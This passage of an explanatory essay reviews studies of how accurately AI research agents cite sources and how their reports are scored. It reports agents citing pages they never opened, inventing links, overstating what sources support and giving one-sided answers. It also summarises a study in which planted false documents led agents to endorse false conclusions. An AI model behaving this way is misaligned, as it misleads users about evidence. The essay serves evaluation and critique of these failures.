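A failed fact check does not mean that the claim is false, since the evidence may be on another page. The test is also stricter than ALCE on sentences that cite more than one source. If a sentence says that transfers raised enrolment in Malawi and Morocco and cites one study for each country, ALCE would join the two studies and pass the sentence. Onweller and colleagues compare the whole sentence with each study separately, so both citations could fail.

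### Why might more searching lead to worse citations?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (actions such as running a search). The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
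| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average drop of 42 percentage points, which it writes as "about 42%". GPT-5.4 dropped 62 points and Opus 4.6 dropped 22, so the average describes neither model well. The links still worked and the sources stayed relevant at every depth.

Onweller and colleagues suspect information overload. The more passages a model has to combine, the more likely it is to attach a fact to the wrong one. Some agents divide the work, which could make this worse. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a system in which one part writes the report using one-page notes from other parts, and a fact could lose its source along the way. Agents may also cite pages they have never opened. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages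 it cited. An agent that runs 150 searches collects many snippets that it could cite without opening the pages.

The scoring method alone could also produce a fall. A longer search probably leads to more sentences that combine several sources, which a one-source-at-a-time check penalises. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If longer reports have longer passages, the program tests more of the agent's own linking remarks against a source that was never meant to support them.

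The size of the fall is also uncertain because GPT-5.4 scored higher in the main test than in the depth test. It scored 47.7% in the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. In the depth test it scored 37.2% with a limit of 100 calls and 16.7% with a limit of 150. Depth alone can't explain the gap between the two tests. The scores at two calls may also rest on few citations, because an agent can't cite many pages after two calls.

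To find out whether the agents or the scoring caused the gap, people could check a random sample of sentences from short and long runs, seeing all of each sentence's sources together. If the gap mostly disappeared, the scoring would be at fault. The existing human check, which reviewed 50 to 100 of the automated judge's decisions, is too small to settle this. I suspect both play a part, and the steady decline for Opus 4.6 is hard to dismiss as noise. Either way, a tool's citation score after a quick search is weak evidence of how accurate the citations in its long reports are.

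### Dead links and invented links

When a link doesn't open, the page may have since disappeared, in which case the tool probably found a real source. But the page may also never have existed, and then the tool may have had no source at all.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to distinguish stale links from invented ones. For their April 2026 study, they collected 53,090 links from answers to 100 research questions and 168,021 from answers to expert questions in 32 fields. They requested each page and looked up the failures in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old copies of web pages. They classed a failed link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as invented otherwise.

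The first set gave usable results for ten systems, which account for 23,269 of its links. Depending on the system, 3.0% to 13.3% of links were invented, and 5.4% to 18.5% failed in total, including the invented ones. Most of the systems date from 2025, and all are now outdated.

| System | Links | Did not open | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
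| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

About two-thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once led to real pages. GPT-4o had fewer failed links, but none of them had an archived copy, which suggests that GPT-4o wrote some addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results.

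Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. The deep research figure comes from two agents, and Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average for ordinary models, so the higher overall rate reflects Gemini more than deep research agents in general.

The researchers call their rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that blocked automated visitors. I would be more cautious, because a real page that vanished before anyone archived it also counts as invented, which could inflate the rates. The handling of Reddit links also makes a large difference. Reddit, which limits automated checks, made up 18% of GPT-5.1's links in the expert set. The researchers counted those links as working after spot checks, which gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate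 of 8.5%. Counting them all as failures would have raised it to 26.7%.

Across the three models in the expert set, the share of links that did not open ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The differences within a single model were larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had 5.3% and GPT-5.1 had 7.1%. An overall rate would therefore be much too low for a doctor using Claude. However, the researchers took these links from each provider's search tool records. Some may be search results that the answer never cited, so the rates for each field may partly reflect out-of-date search indexes.

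Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program, urlhealth, so they could check their links while answering and replace the bad ones. The program reports whether a link works and whether the archive has a copy. On 435 questions, the share of links that failed dropped from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links still failed.

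These low rates leave out the 10–20% of links that the program could not classify, mostly because sites blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 such links from the uncorrected answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share of unclassified links were dead after correction, another one or two links in every hundred would be broken.

I think the correction method is worth having, but it can make unsupported claims harder to spot. An invented link is sometimes the only visible sign that a claim came from the model's memory. If the model replaces it with a working link on the same topic, readers lose that sign even though the claim is no better supported. A developer who adds such a tool should therefore measure again how often the cited sources support the claims.

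### Fabricated references in published papers

References to papers often come without a link, so a checker has to search databases for the title, and a failed search is only weak evidence that the paper doesn't exist. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on 104 references, of which 33 had problems such as wrong titles or authors. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 references without problems, so 47% of its flags were correct.

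Errors in checking citations can greatly inflate an audit's count of fabrications. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) reported in January that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on AI could not be traced. In November, İlter corrected the figure to 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among 9,012. Extracting references from PDF files had garbled many of the identifiers, and none of the 939 citations first counted as "phantoms" was fabricated. The 13 real fabrications were harder to catch. Nine of them mixed details of a real paper with invented ones, and two of those nine carried the real paper's correct identifier.

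The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the online archives arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The researchers searched scholarly databases for each title and calculated the share without a match. Some real references never match, because of typing errors or because no database lists the work. To avoid much of this problem, the researchers estimated the unmatched rate from the years before language models were widely used and counted only the excess over that rate.

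Suppose, hypothetically, that 2.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 2.3% had none in 2025. Among a million references from 2025, 23,000 would have no match, but the method would count only the 3,000 above the 2021 rate as fabricated. Errors in reading the files mostly cancel out if they are as common in 2025 as in 2021.

The result, published in May 2026, was an estimated 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. They made up 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% on PubMed Central. The estimate is conservative because the method misses invented citations that carry a real paper's title, and because the subtraction removes any fabrication that was already common before chatbots. It could still be too high if authors now cite more real works that databases don't list, such as blog posts and software. The method also can't identify which unmatched references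 are fabricated.

An audit with a stricter definition of fabrication found a far lower rate. Badalova and Mayr compare Zhao and colleagues' audit with one that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*, which checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a standard identifier, and counted one as fabricated only if the identifier's record did not match and the title could not be found anywhere. It found 4,046 fabricated references. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, so one of the figures probably has two digits swapped.) In 2025, one paper in 458 had at least one fabricated reference. At about 50 references per paper, the 0.27% in Zhao and colleagues' audit would mean one fabricated reference for every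 seven or eight papers. Both audits found a steep rise since 2023.

Neither figure is a tool's error rate. The total includes references that people found without AI, and authors remove some of the fabricated ones before they submit. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 references come from an assistant. Three fabricated references reach print if the assistant fabricates 15 and authors catch 12, or if a better assistant fabricates three and nobody checks. The published rate is about 0.3% in both cases, although the first assistant fabricates five times as many references. The published rate could also rise because more authors use AI, even while the tools improve.

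Later checks catch few of the remaining fabrications. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, and that 85.3% of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions. Some fabricated references now have Google Scholar entries because other papers cite them. A research assistant that checks whether a source exists by searching for its title may therefore accept a fabricated one.

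### If every citation passed

The conclusions of an assistant's report may be stronger than its sources justify, even if every claim has a real, relevant and supporting source. For example, an assistant might write that cash transfers keep girls in school and cite a trial that found this, even though two other trials in the report's reference list found an effect only where a school was nearby.

Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. To measure it, they have one AI agent search the cited documents for evidence supporting each main conclusion in a report, and another search for evidence that limits or contradicts it. An automated judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. Across seven systems and four sets of questions, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, which they consider materially misleading. The share was about a quarter for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45–54% for Claude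 Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. An agent told to look for objections will tend to find some, so the ranking of systems is probably more trustworthy than the exact shares.

Even this check covers only the documents the report cites. It would not reveal a large trial that the search missed, or errors in a cited trial's own data.

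## If the citations hold up, is the answer right?

A citation check compares a claim with a document, and the document may be wrong. If a trial's count of the girls in school is wrong, a report can quote the result exactly, link to the right page and still be false. A tool can therefore get better at supporting its claims without its answers becoming more accurate.

A claim can mislead even when its citation supports it, as three fictional examples show. In the first, an assistant repeats the $10 monthly payment listed on a ministry's 2019 web page, although the ministry has since raised it to $15. In the second, the assistant cites one team's finding that attendance conditions doubled a programme's effect, but omits another team's reanalysis of the same data, which found no difference. In the third, it reads the six trials that found large effects but not the six that found none.

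Sometimes an assistant's conclusion appears in none of the sources it cites. Suppose one study shows that cash transfers raise girls' school attendance, and another shows that girls who stay in school longer earn more. An assistant may conclude that the transfers raise women's earnings. Both citations hold up, but neither study tested that conclusion. Girls who attend only because of a payment may gain less from school than those who would have gone anyway.

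### Accurate citations of bad evidence

When a journal retracts a paper, it declares the paper unreliable, but the text often stays online, and a citation to it can still pass a check that the source supports the claim. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested how nine free AI tools handled 15 retracted articles, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article, then asked whether the article had been retracted and why.

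ChatGPT 5 did best, giving five correct answers for eight of the 15 articles. Three academic research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. SciSpace also included the retracted article without a warning for eight of the 15 topics. Ten of the articles were the most cited retracted papers on Retraction Watch's list.

An average score can hide a system's failure to check for retractions. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score equal to one minus the share of supporting citations that go to retracted papers without a warning. Retractions are so rare that a system that cites broadly from the literature may score about 0.998 without checking for them. The score is informative only on topics where retracted papers cluster.

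A single false source can lead an agent to a false conclusion. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote credible-looking documents that supported false conclusions and exposed deep research agents to them. Without such a document, none of the agents' reports endorsed the false conclusion. With one, 54.7% did on average. The researchers had kept only documents that five models with web search all recognised as misleading when asked directly, yet agents powered by three of those models still built reports on them. The researchers tailored the documents to the question, so the result shows how vulnerable agents are to such sources, not how often they encounter them.

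### One-sided answers with good citations

Even sound sources can mislead if the selection is skewed. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models 200 review questions, each with a fixed pool of about 16 studies. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence, and the models had four rounds to open studies. The average score of the opened studies differed by 0.24 depending on whether the supporting or the opposing studies came first, even though the pool was the same.

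A statistical correction for how likely the search was to open each study reduced that shift by 39%. The correction requires a known pool of studies and a log of those probabilities, which users of commercial agents don't have.

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured one-sidedness in nine public search and deep research systems as of 27 August 2025. They used 168 debate questions from the website ProCon and 135 research questions from experts, and GPT-5 judged the answers on eight measures:

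- **Answer:** whether it is one-sided, whether it is both one-sided and very confident, and what share of its statements are relevant.
- **Sources:** what share the answer never cites, what share it needs to support its statements, and what share of relevant statements have no support in any listed source.
- **Citations:** accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the statement, and thoroughness, the share of all the supporting links between statements and sources that the answer cites.

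| Deep research agent | One-sided answers to debate questions | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 50.3% | 53.6% |

The paper summarises citation accuracy as 40–80%. The 40% probably comes from Gemini's score, which is 40.3% in the paper's text but 50.3% in its table.

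The last column is hard to reconcile with the others. According to the published averages, a Perplexity report had about six citations, three or four of them accurate, yet almost none of its roughly seven relevant statements had a supporting source. If both figures are right, nearly all the accurate citations must have been attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The judge's decisions on support also correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62), so these figures deserve less weight.

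One-sidedness is a simpler measure. An answer needs only one statement on each side to pass. More than half of the answers from GPT-5's agent failed, even though it had the most accurate citations.

Many of the questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and it is reasonable to give a one-sided answer to someone who asks for arguments against a proposition. A one-sided answer may also be correct where the evidence points one way. But the paper also shows GPT-5's agent giving one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, and at most one of those answers can be a fair account of the evidence.

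### Right, wrong and unknown

A more direct test of truth is to look for evidence beyond the report's own sources. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepResearchEval* for 900 reports, 100 from each of nine systems, collected between August and November 2025. An AI agent picked out checkable statements, such as those about numbers, dates and events, and searched the web for evidence. It labelled a statement right if the evidence supported it, wrong if the evidence contradicted it, and unknown if there was too little evidence to tell.

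The paper's main score is the share of statements that are right, so unknown statements count as failures. The last column below leaves them out.

| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Right, without unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% | 91.4% |
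| OpenAI | 46.0 | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 92.8% |
| Grok 4 | 47.2 | 61.8% | 11.5% | 26.7% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% | 85.0% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% | 79.9% |

Perplexity scores 59% if unknown statements count as failures, 80% if they are left out, and 85% if they count as correct. Leaving out the unknowns also changes the ranking, moving Claude ahead of Grok, and OpenAI ahead of DeepSeek.

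For every system, the checker marks more statements unknown than wrong, partly because it needs more evidence to call a statement wrong. Web pages seldom contradict an obscure detail. Suppose a report says that a trial in Zambia enrolled 1,240 girls. If the paper is behind a paywall and no other page gives the number, the checker will mark it unknown, whether the assistant read it in the paper or made it up.

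Wang and colleagues conclude that the risk comes more from weakly grounded claims than from outright errors. The labels can't establish that, because invented details are the errors most likely to be labeled unknown. Someone would have to investigate a sample of the unknown statements by hand. If a tenth of Perplexity's unknown statements were false, a typical report would contain about 11 false statements, rising to about 17 if half were false.

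A "right" label also means only that the checker found web pages that support the statement, and many of those pages may repeat the same retracted study. On a sample of 80 statements, the checker agreed with human experts 73% of the time.

Some systems also had good factual scores but ranked low for overall quality, which included coverage and insight. Manus had the best factual score but came second to last for quality. DeepSeek came last for quality despite a good factual score, and it made the fewest checkable statements.

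### Scoring what a report leaves out

Checking individual claims can't show what a report leaves out. If a report on cash transfers omits its paragraph on students' learning, every remaining claim may be correct and well cited, but a minister reading it won't find out that test scores barely changed.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts who evaluated answers about scholarly papers pointed out incomplete answers without being asked to.

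Automated judges are much worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested them on notes of medical consultations and flawed copies of those notes, some with a fact removed and others with one added or altered. Judges with access to the transcript scored the flawed copy below the original in 79–94% of pairs when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods caught only 37% of the notes with omissions.

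Rubric tests apply the same idea to research reports. A rubric lists what a good answer must contain or avoid. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), human experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, each with a weight from −5 to 5. An automated judge gives a report 1 for meeting a criterion, 0.5 for partly meeting it and 0 for missing it. Each value is multiplied by its criterion's weight, and the score is the sum of the results divided by the sum of the positive weights.

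Suppose a rubric for the cash-transfer question gives 5 points for the effect on enrolment, 4 for distinguishing enrolment from learning, 2 for the cost per extra child in school, and −4 for claiming that conditions are essential. A report that covers enrolment, gets half the points for distinguishing it from learning, and omits cost scores (5 + 2 + 0)/11, or 64%. If it also claims that conditions are essential, it scores 3/11, or 27%.

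Of the three agents in the test, published in November 2025, Gemini's scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without credit for partly met criteria, the scores fell to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%.

Two kinds of criteria accounted for 45–50% of the failures. One was requirements the question left unstated, such as mentioning side effects when explaining a treatment. The other was synthesis, where agents listed facts without connecting them. Unstated requirements were also among the most common criteria, which would increase their share of failures even if agents met them as often as the others.

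A buyer who compared only citation accuracy would have chosen Perplexity's agent, which had the lowest rubric score. Its citations were 90% accurate, against 81% for Gemini's, but its rubric score was 11 points lower than Gemini's. It also produced fewer citations, 31 to Gemini's 111.

A rubric can only contain what its writers thought of. The experts behind ResearchRubrics had strong backgrounds in science and technology and chose familiar topics, but they were not specialists in each one. A report that included an important trial they didn't know about would get no credit for it.

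In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) generate much longer lists of criteria automatically. They start from a Wikipedia article, follow links up to three steps away and turn each selected link into a criterion about how the two topics are related. Each of the 144 questions has about 306 criteria, which the agents are not shown. Breadth measures how well a report covers the main branches of the topic, and depth measures how far it follows them. Overall coverage is the square root of breadth times depth, so a report must do well on both to get a high score.

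The researchers tested 16 agents in July and August 2026. Claude Opus 5 came first with an overall score of 57.0% (53.1% for breadth and 61.9% for depth), followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.8%. Average coverage across agents ranged from 28.6% for industrial topics to 53.7% for software development, with health at 50.1%.

These scores do not mean that the best agent misses 43% of what matters, because a report can be excellent without mentioning 300 related facts, and the criteria depend on what Wikipedia links to. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% when it could search only a copy of Wikipedia and 36.5% with its own web search. The two set-ups also differed in workflow, but one would expect this gap if the test rewards resemblance to Wikipedia.

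The scores also depend on which model builds the test. When Kimi K2.6 built it instead of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5's score on the ten cases compared fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The rankings are more trustworthy than the percentages because they largely matched the rankings of three experts who rated 72 of the reports.

Omissions can also occur within a single claim. A trial's finding that transfers raised attendance among girls aged 13 to 16 in one district might be summarised as "transfers raise attendance". *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, *eLife*, October 2026) discusses this loss of context and cites a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee that compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original papers. Three of the models, now outdated, overgeneralised in 26–73% of their summaries.

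How much a summary can safely leave out depends on its purpose. The short version above is enough to decide whether to read the trial, but not to decide which districts should get the money. Spitale and Germani worry that people will use summaries written for the first kind of decision to make the second, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet traced an AI summary from one use to the other.

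They want tools to report how easily a reader can recover the missing context, using three measures. Coverage is the share of claims with a link to a source, depth is the effort it takes to get from a claim to the supporting passage, and warrant is another name for citation support. All three would help a reader find out which girls the trial studied. But the measures apply only to claims in the summary, so they would not reveal a missing trial.

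### The case for checking citations anyway

The main advantage of citation support is that people can check it without settling the scientific question. Two economists who disagree about attendance conditions can still agree on whether a table gives a 60% rise in odds. The checker has to understand the source but doesn't need to know the rest of the literature, and a new trial won't change whether the source supports the claim. A failed check also shows the developer which sentence to fix.

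If a developer optimises for citation support alone, an assistant can score well by avoiding conclusions that draw on several sources, even though those conclusions are often why someone wanted the report. The assistant also gets no credit for noticing a retraction or opening a study with conflicting results.

A minister's adviser with a report on cash transfers could start with the citations, because a report with bad citations isn't worth more of their time. If the citations hold up, the adviser could check whether journals have retracted any of the main trials, and compare the reference list with a recent systematic review's to see what is missing.

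## Who can judge whether an answer is right?

An accuracy figure depends on who or what decides which answers are right. A tester can ask experts, compare the answers with a fixed gold standard, or use an automated judge.

Experts cost the most per answer. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, March 2026), a study of deep research reports, took more than 400 hours of expert and in-house work to label 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. At the roughly $30 an hour that outside experts earned, that comes to about $13 a claim. The study's AI verifier cost $1.16 a claim, or 21 cents when it checked ten claims at a time with some loss of accuracy. A gold standard takes a lot of work to build, but it can then be reused with little extra effort. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) relied on one that took reviewers about a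 year to compile from 536 papers.

### Experts working alone

Huang and colleagues wanted to know how far they could trust expert labels. They recruited PhD students who had published in the field they would check, such as public health or control theory. Each student wrote six research questions, deep research agents answered them, and the student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The students then labelled about 40 claims per report as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, using the wider literature as well as the cited sources.

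About a quarter of the claims, 143 in all, were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made 120 of these by altering real sentences to make them wrong, copying mistakes from real reports such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. They only had to confirm that each change introduced an error, which is much easier than checking a claim from scratch. The other 23 were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that a model and then a person had checked against the cited source.

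Working without AI help, the experts labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Marking all of them as unsupported would have scored 84%, since 120 were false. The experts must have missed at least 33 of those false claims, even though they knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing.

The experts later confirmed 99.3% of the hidden answers when they saw how the researchers had made them, so bad test questions don't explain the result. But the claims came from 15 reports, three per expert, so the figure probably describes only five people. False claims were also much more common among the hidden tests than among the reports' own claims, where about 27% lacked support, so an expert who trusts most of what they read would do worse on the test than in ordinary use.

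A second expert may not help much. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Experts who work independently can disagree a lot. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), language researchers compared pairs of chatbot answers without knowing which model wrote them. The two annotators whose work met the study's quality criteria agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

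### Revising the answers through audits

Huang and colleagues then treated the experts' labels as open to revision. An AI verifier checked each claim and, where it disagreed with the current label, submitted its evidence and reasoning. The expert changed the label only if the verifier's case was stronger than the case for keeping it. They scored the verifier after the revisions.

Three rounds of this, each with a stronger verifier, raised the accuracy of the labels on the hidden claims from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The three rounds together took about a third of the total expert time, because each round had fewer disputes than the last.

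In the first round, the AI alone was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, so the experts and AI combined, at 80.4%, did better than either alone. The experts accepted the AI's correction about 80% of the time when only the AI was right, and kept their own answer about 83% of the time when only they were right. Both were wrong on another 11% of claims, and none of those labels improved, because an audit starts only when the two disagree.

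This makes the process partly circular. If the experts and the AI make the same error, it stays in the benchmark and the AI gets credit for matching it. The researchers can count such errors in the hidden claims but not in the other 478 claims in the test set. A persuasive but wrong argument can also turn a correct label into an incorrect one.

The comparison between verifiers has a similar problem. The team's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, proposed revisions in the second and third rounds, then scored 83.4% on the revised benchmark. That put it 14 points ahead of GPT-Researcher, which had proposed none. Some of that lead may come from labels that DeepFact-Eval helped to write.

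Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit a benchmark to the tendencies of the AI systems that revise it. They plan to have AI systems do most of the future auditing, and to have experts audit again once updates have changed more than 5% of the labels. The hidden claims are the best safeguard, because their answers do not depend on the audits.

### When the gold standard is wrong

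Fixed gold standards contain errors too. The verifier DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6% of the human labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. After experts reviewed the disagreements, its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7%, so about two-thirds of its apparent mistakes were problems with the benchmark. However, reviewing only the disagreements could raise the verifier's score but not lower it, because answers that the verifier and SciFact both had wrong still counted as right.

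Some questions also have more than one good answer. *Hallucination vs interpretation* (Long, Boscardin and colleagues, 2025) compared data extracted by GPT-4o, a now outdated model, with the published data table of a review of AI in medical education. The table covered 187 publications and 17 questions, which gave 3,179 pairs of answers.

The AI and human answers differed in 769 pairs, or 24.2%. Long and colleagues checked both answers against the original papers. A tester who instead treated the published table as correct might have reported that the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time.

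| What the check found | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer was inaccurate | 48 | 1.5% |
| Human answer was inaccurate | 139 | 4.4% |
| An answer lacked detail or was in a neighbouring category | 253 | 8.0% |
| Both answers were complete and justifiable | 330 | 10.4% |

(The rows add up to 770, presumably because both answers were inaccurate in one pair.)

All 48 of the AI's inaccuracies were major omissions or misclassifications, and none was fabricated. The human errors, by contrast, included statements that the papers did not make, such as naming a country where no part of the study took place. Most of the disagreement was over details or interpretation, such as why a study had used AI. On a sample of 30 papers and five questions, two sets of human answers agreed with each other no better than the AI agreed with people.

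The 1.5% is probably too low. The researchers examined only pairs where the AI and the human differed, so they missed any error both made. They also used GPT-5-mini, from the same company as GPT-4o, to help find the errors. And they had refined their prompts until the AI's answers matched the human table as closely as possible, which a user with a new set of papers could not do.

Most of the analysis excludes GPT-5 because its training data apparently included the published review. A public gold standard can lose its value when a newer model may reproduce memorized answers instead of extracting them.

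One person's work is a weak gold standard, even for ordinary data extraction. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) compared human extraction with a consensus answer on 602 data points from 43 studies, and the human answers were correct 86.7% of the time. When Elicit and the human gave the same answer, it was always correct. But if reviewers reached the consensus mainly by settling disagreements, they would have counted shared answers as correct almost automatically.

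### How Elicit scores its own answers

Elicit's *Trust at scale*, a blog post from July 2024, explains how the company combines a gold standard with an automated judge to test data extraction:

1. Staff write gold answers to standard questions about a set of papers, such as which treatment a trial tested.
2. Elicit answers the same questions from the same papers.
3. A prompt gives a language model both answers and asks whether they mean the same thing. The model replies "true" or "false", and the share of "true" replies is the accuracy score.
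4. People score some of the answers themselves and compare their scores with the judge's. If the two disagree too often, staff change the prompt or the model and repeat the check.
5. Once agreement is high enough, the judge scores new versions of Elicit without further human checks.

In one example, a trial gave men ashwagandha, a herbal extract. The gold answer gives the active ingredient, a daily dose of 21 mg and a duration of eight weeks. Elicit's answer adds the brand and says the dose came in two tablets. The judge should treat these answers as the same but reject one that gives the dose as 12 mg. The prompt sets a stricter standard for numbers than for summaries, which can be worded in many acceptable ways.

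Comparing two short answers is easier than deciding from scratch whether one is accurate, but the result depends on the gold answers being correct. Elicit says it found and fixed mistakes in its gold answers. The human check takes less than a day, but staff must repeat it whenever they change the judge or the prompt. Partly for that reason, Elicit was still using older versions of GPT-4 as its extraction judge in 2024.

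In March 2025 Elicit reported that its automated checks agreed with manual checks 89% of the time. By then the judge saw the full paper as well as the gold answer. The 89% figure does not show that the judge can spot errors. If 89% of the answers in the check were accurate, a judge that called every answer accurate would agree with people 89% of the time without catching any errors. Elicit did not publish how many answers were in the check, or how many disagreements were good answers that the judge failed and how many were bad answers that it passed.

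That split matters a lot when interpreting the 94% extraction accuracy that Elicit reported using this method. If the 89% agreement held for those answers, the judge was wrong on 11 of every 100, and the true accuracy could be anywhere from 83% to 95%. It would be 83% if all 11 were bad answers that the judge passed, and 95% if the judge failed six good answers and passed five bad ones.

### Correcting for a faulty judge

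A tester can correct the score by measuring the judge's sensitivity (here, the share of right answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it catches). The judge passes some right answers and some wrong ones, so:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

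Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. A judge that passes 99% of right answers but catches only 30% of wrong ones will pass 891 right answers and 70 wrong ones, or 961 in total. The tool is 90% accurate but looks 96% accurate. The formula gives the true rate: (0.961 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.30 − 1) = 0.261 / 0.29 = 0.90.

This judge also makes tools look more alike than they are. A tool that was only 80% accurate would score about 93%, so a real gap of ten points would shrink to three.

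Language models can be lenient judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested them on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

The formula comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges. The tester still needs people to score some answers to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and a good tool produces few wrong answers from which to estimate specificity. If people find 20 wrong answers and the judge has caught six of them, the estimated specificity is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. With an observed rate of 96.1%, the corrected accuracy could then be anywhere from 79% to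 94%.

Correcting a poor judge's scores may be no better than relying on human judgments alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than a simple average of the same number of human votes. On an easier benchmark, a judge was accurate enough.

The correction can also make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between tools. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small, older models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, Qwen's false lead grew to 33 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers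 from its wrong ones, though it did better with Qwen's. A developer should therefore check the judge on each tool's answers before comparing the tools.

Some literature-review research already includes a correction. *SciLitBench* (2026) adjusts its judge's scores using 29,724 labelled decisions on 100 papers.

### Combining a few human scores with many automated ones

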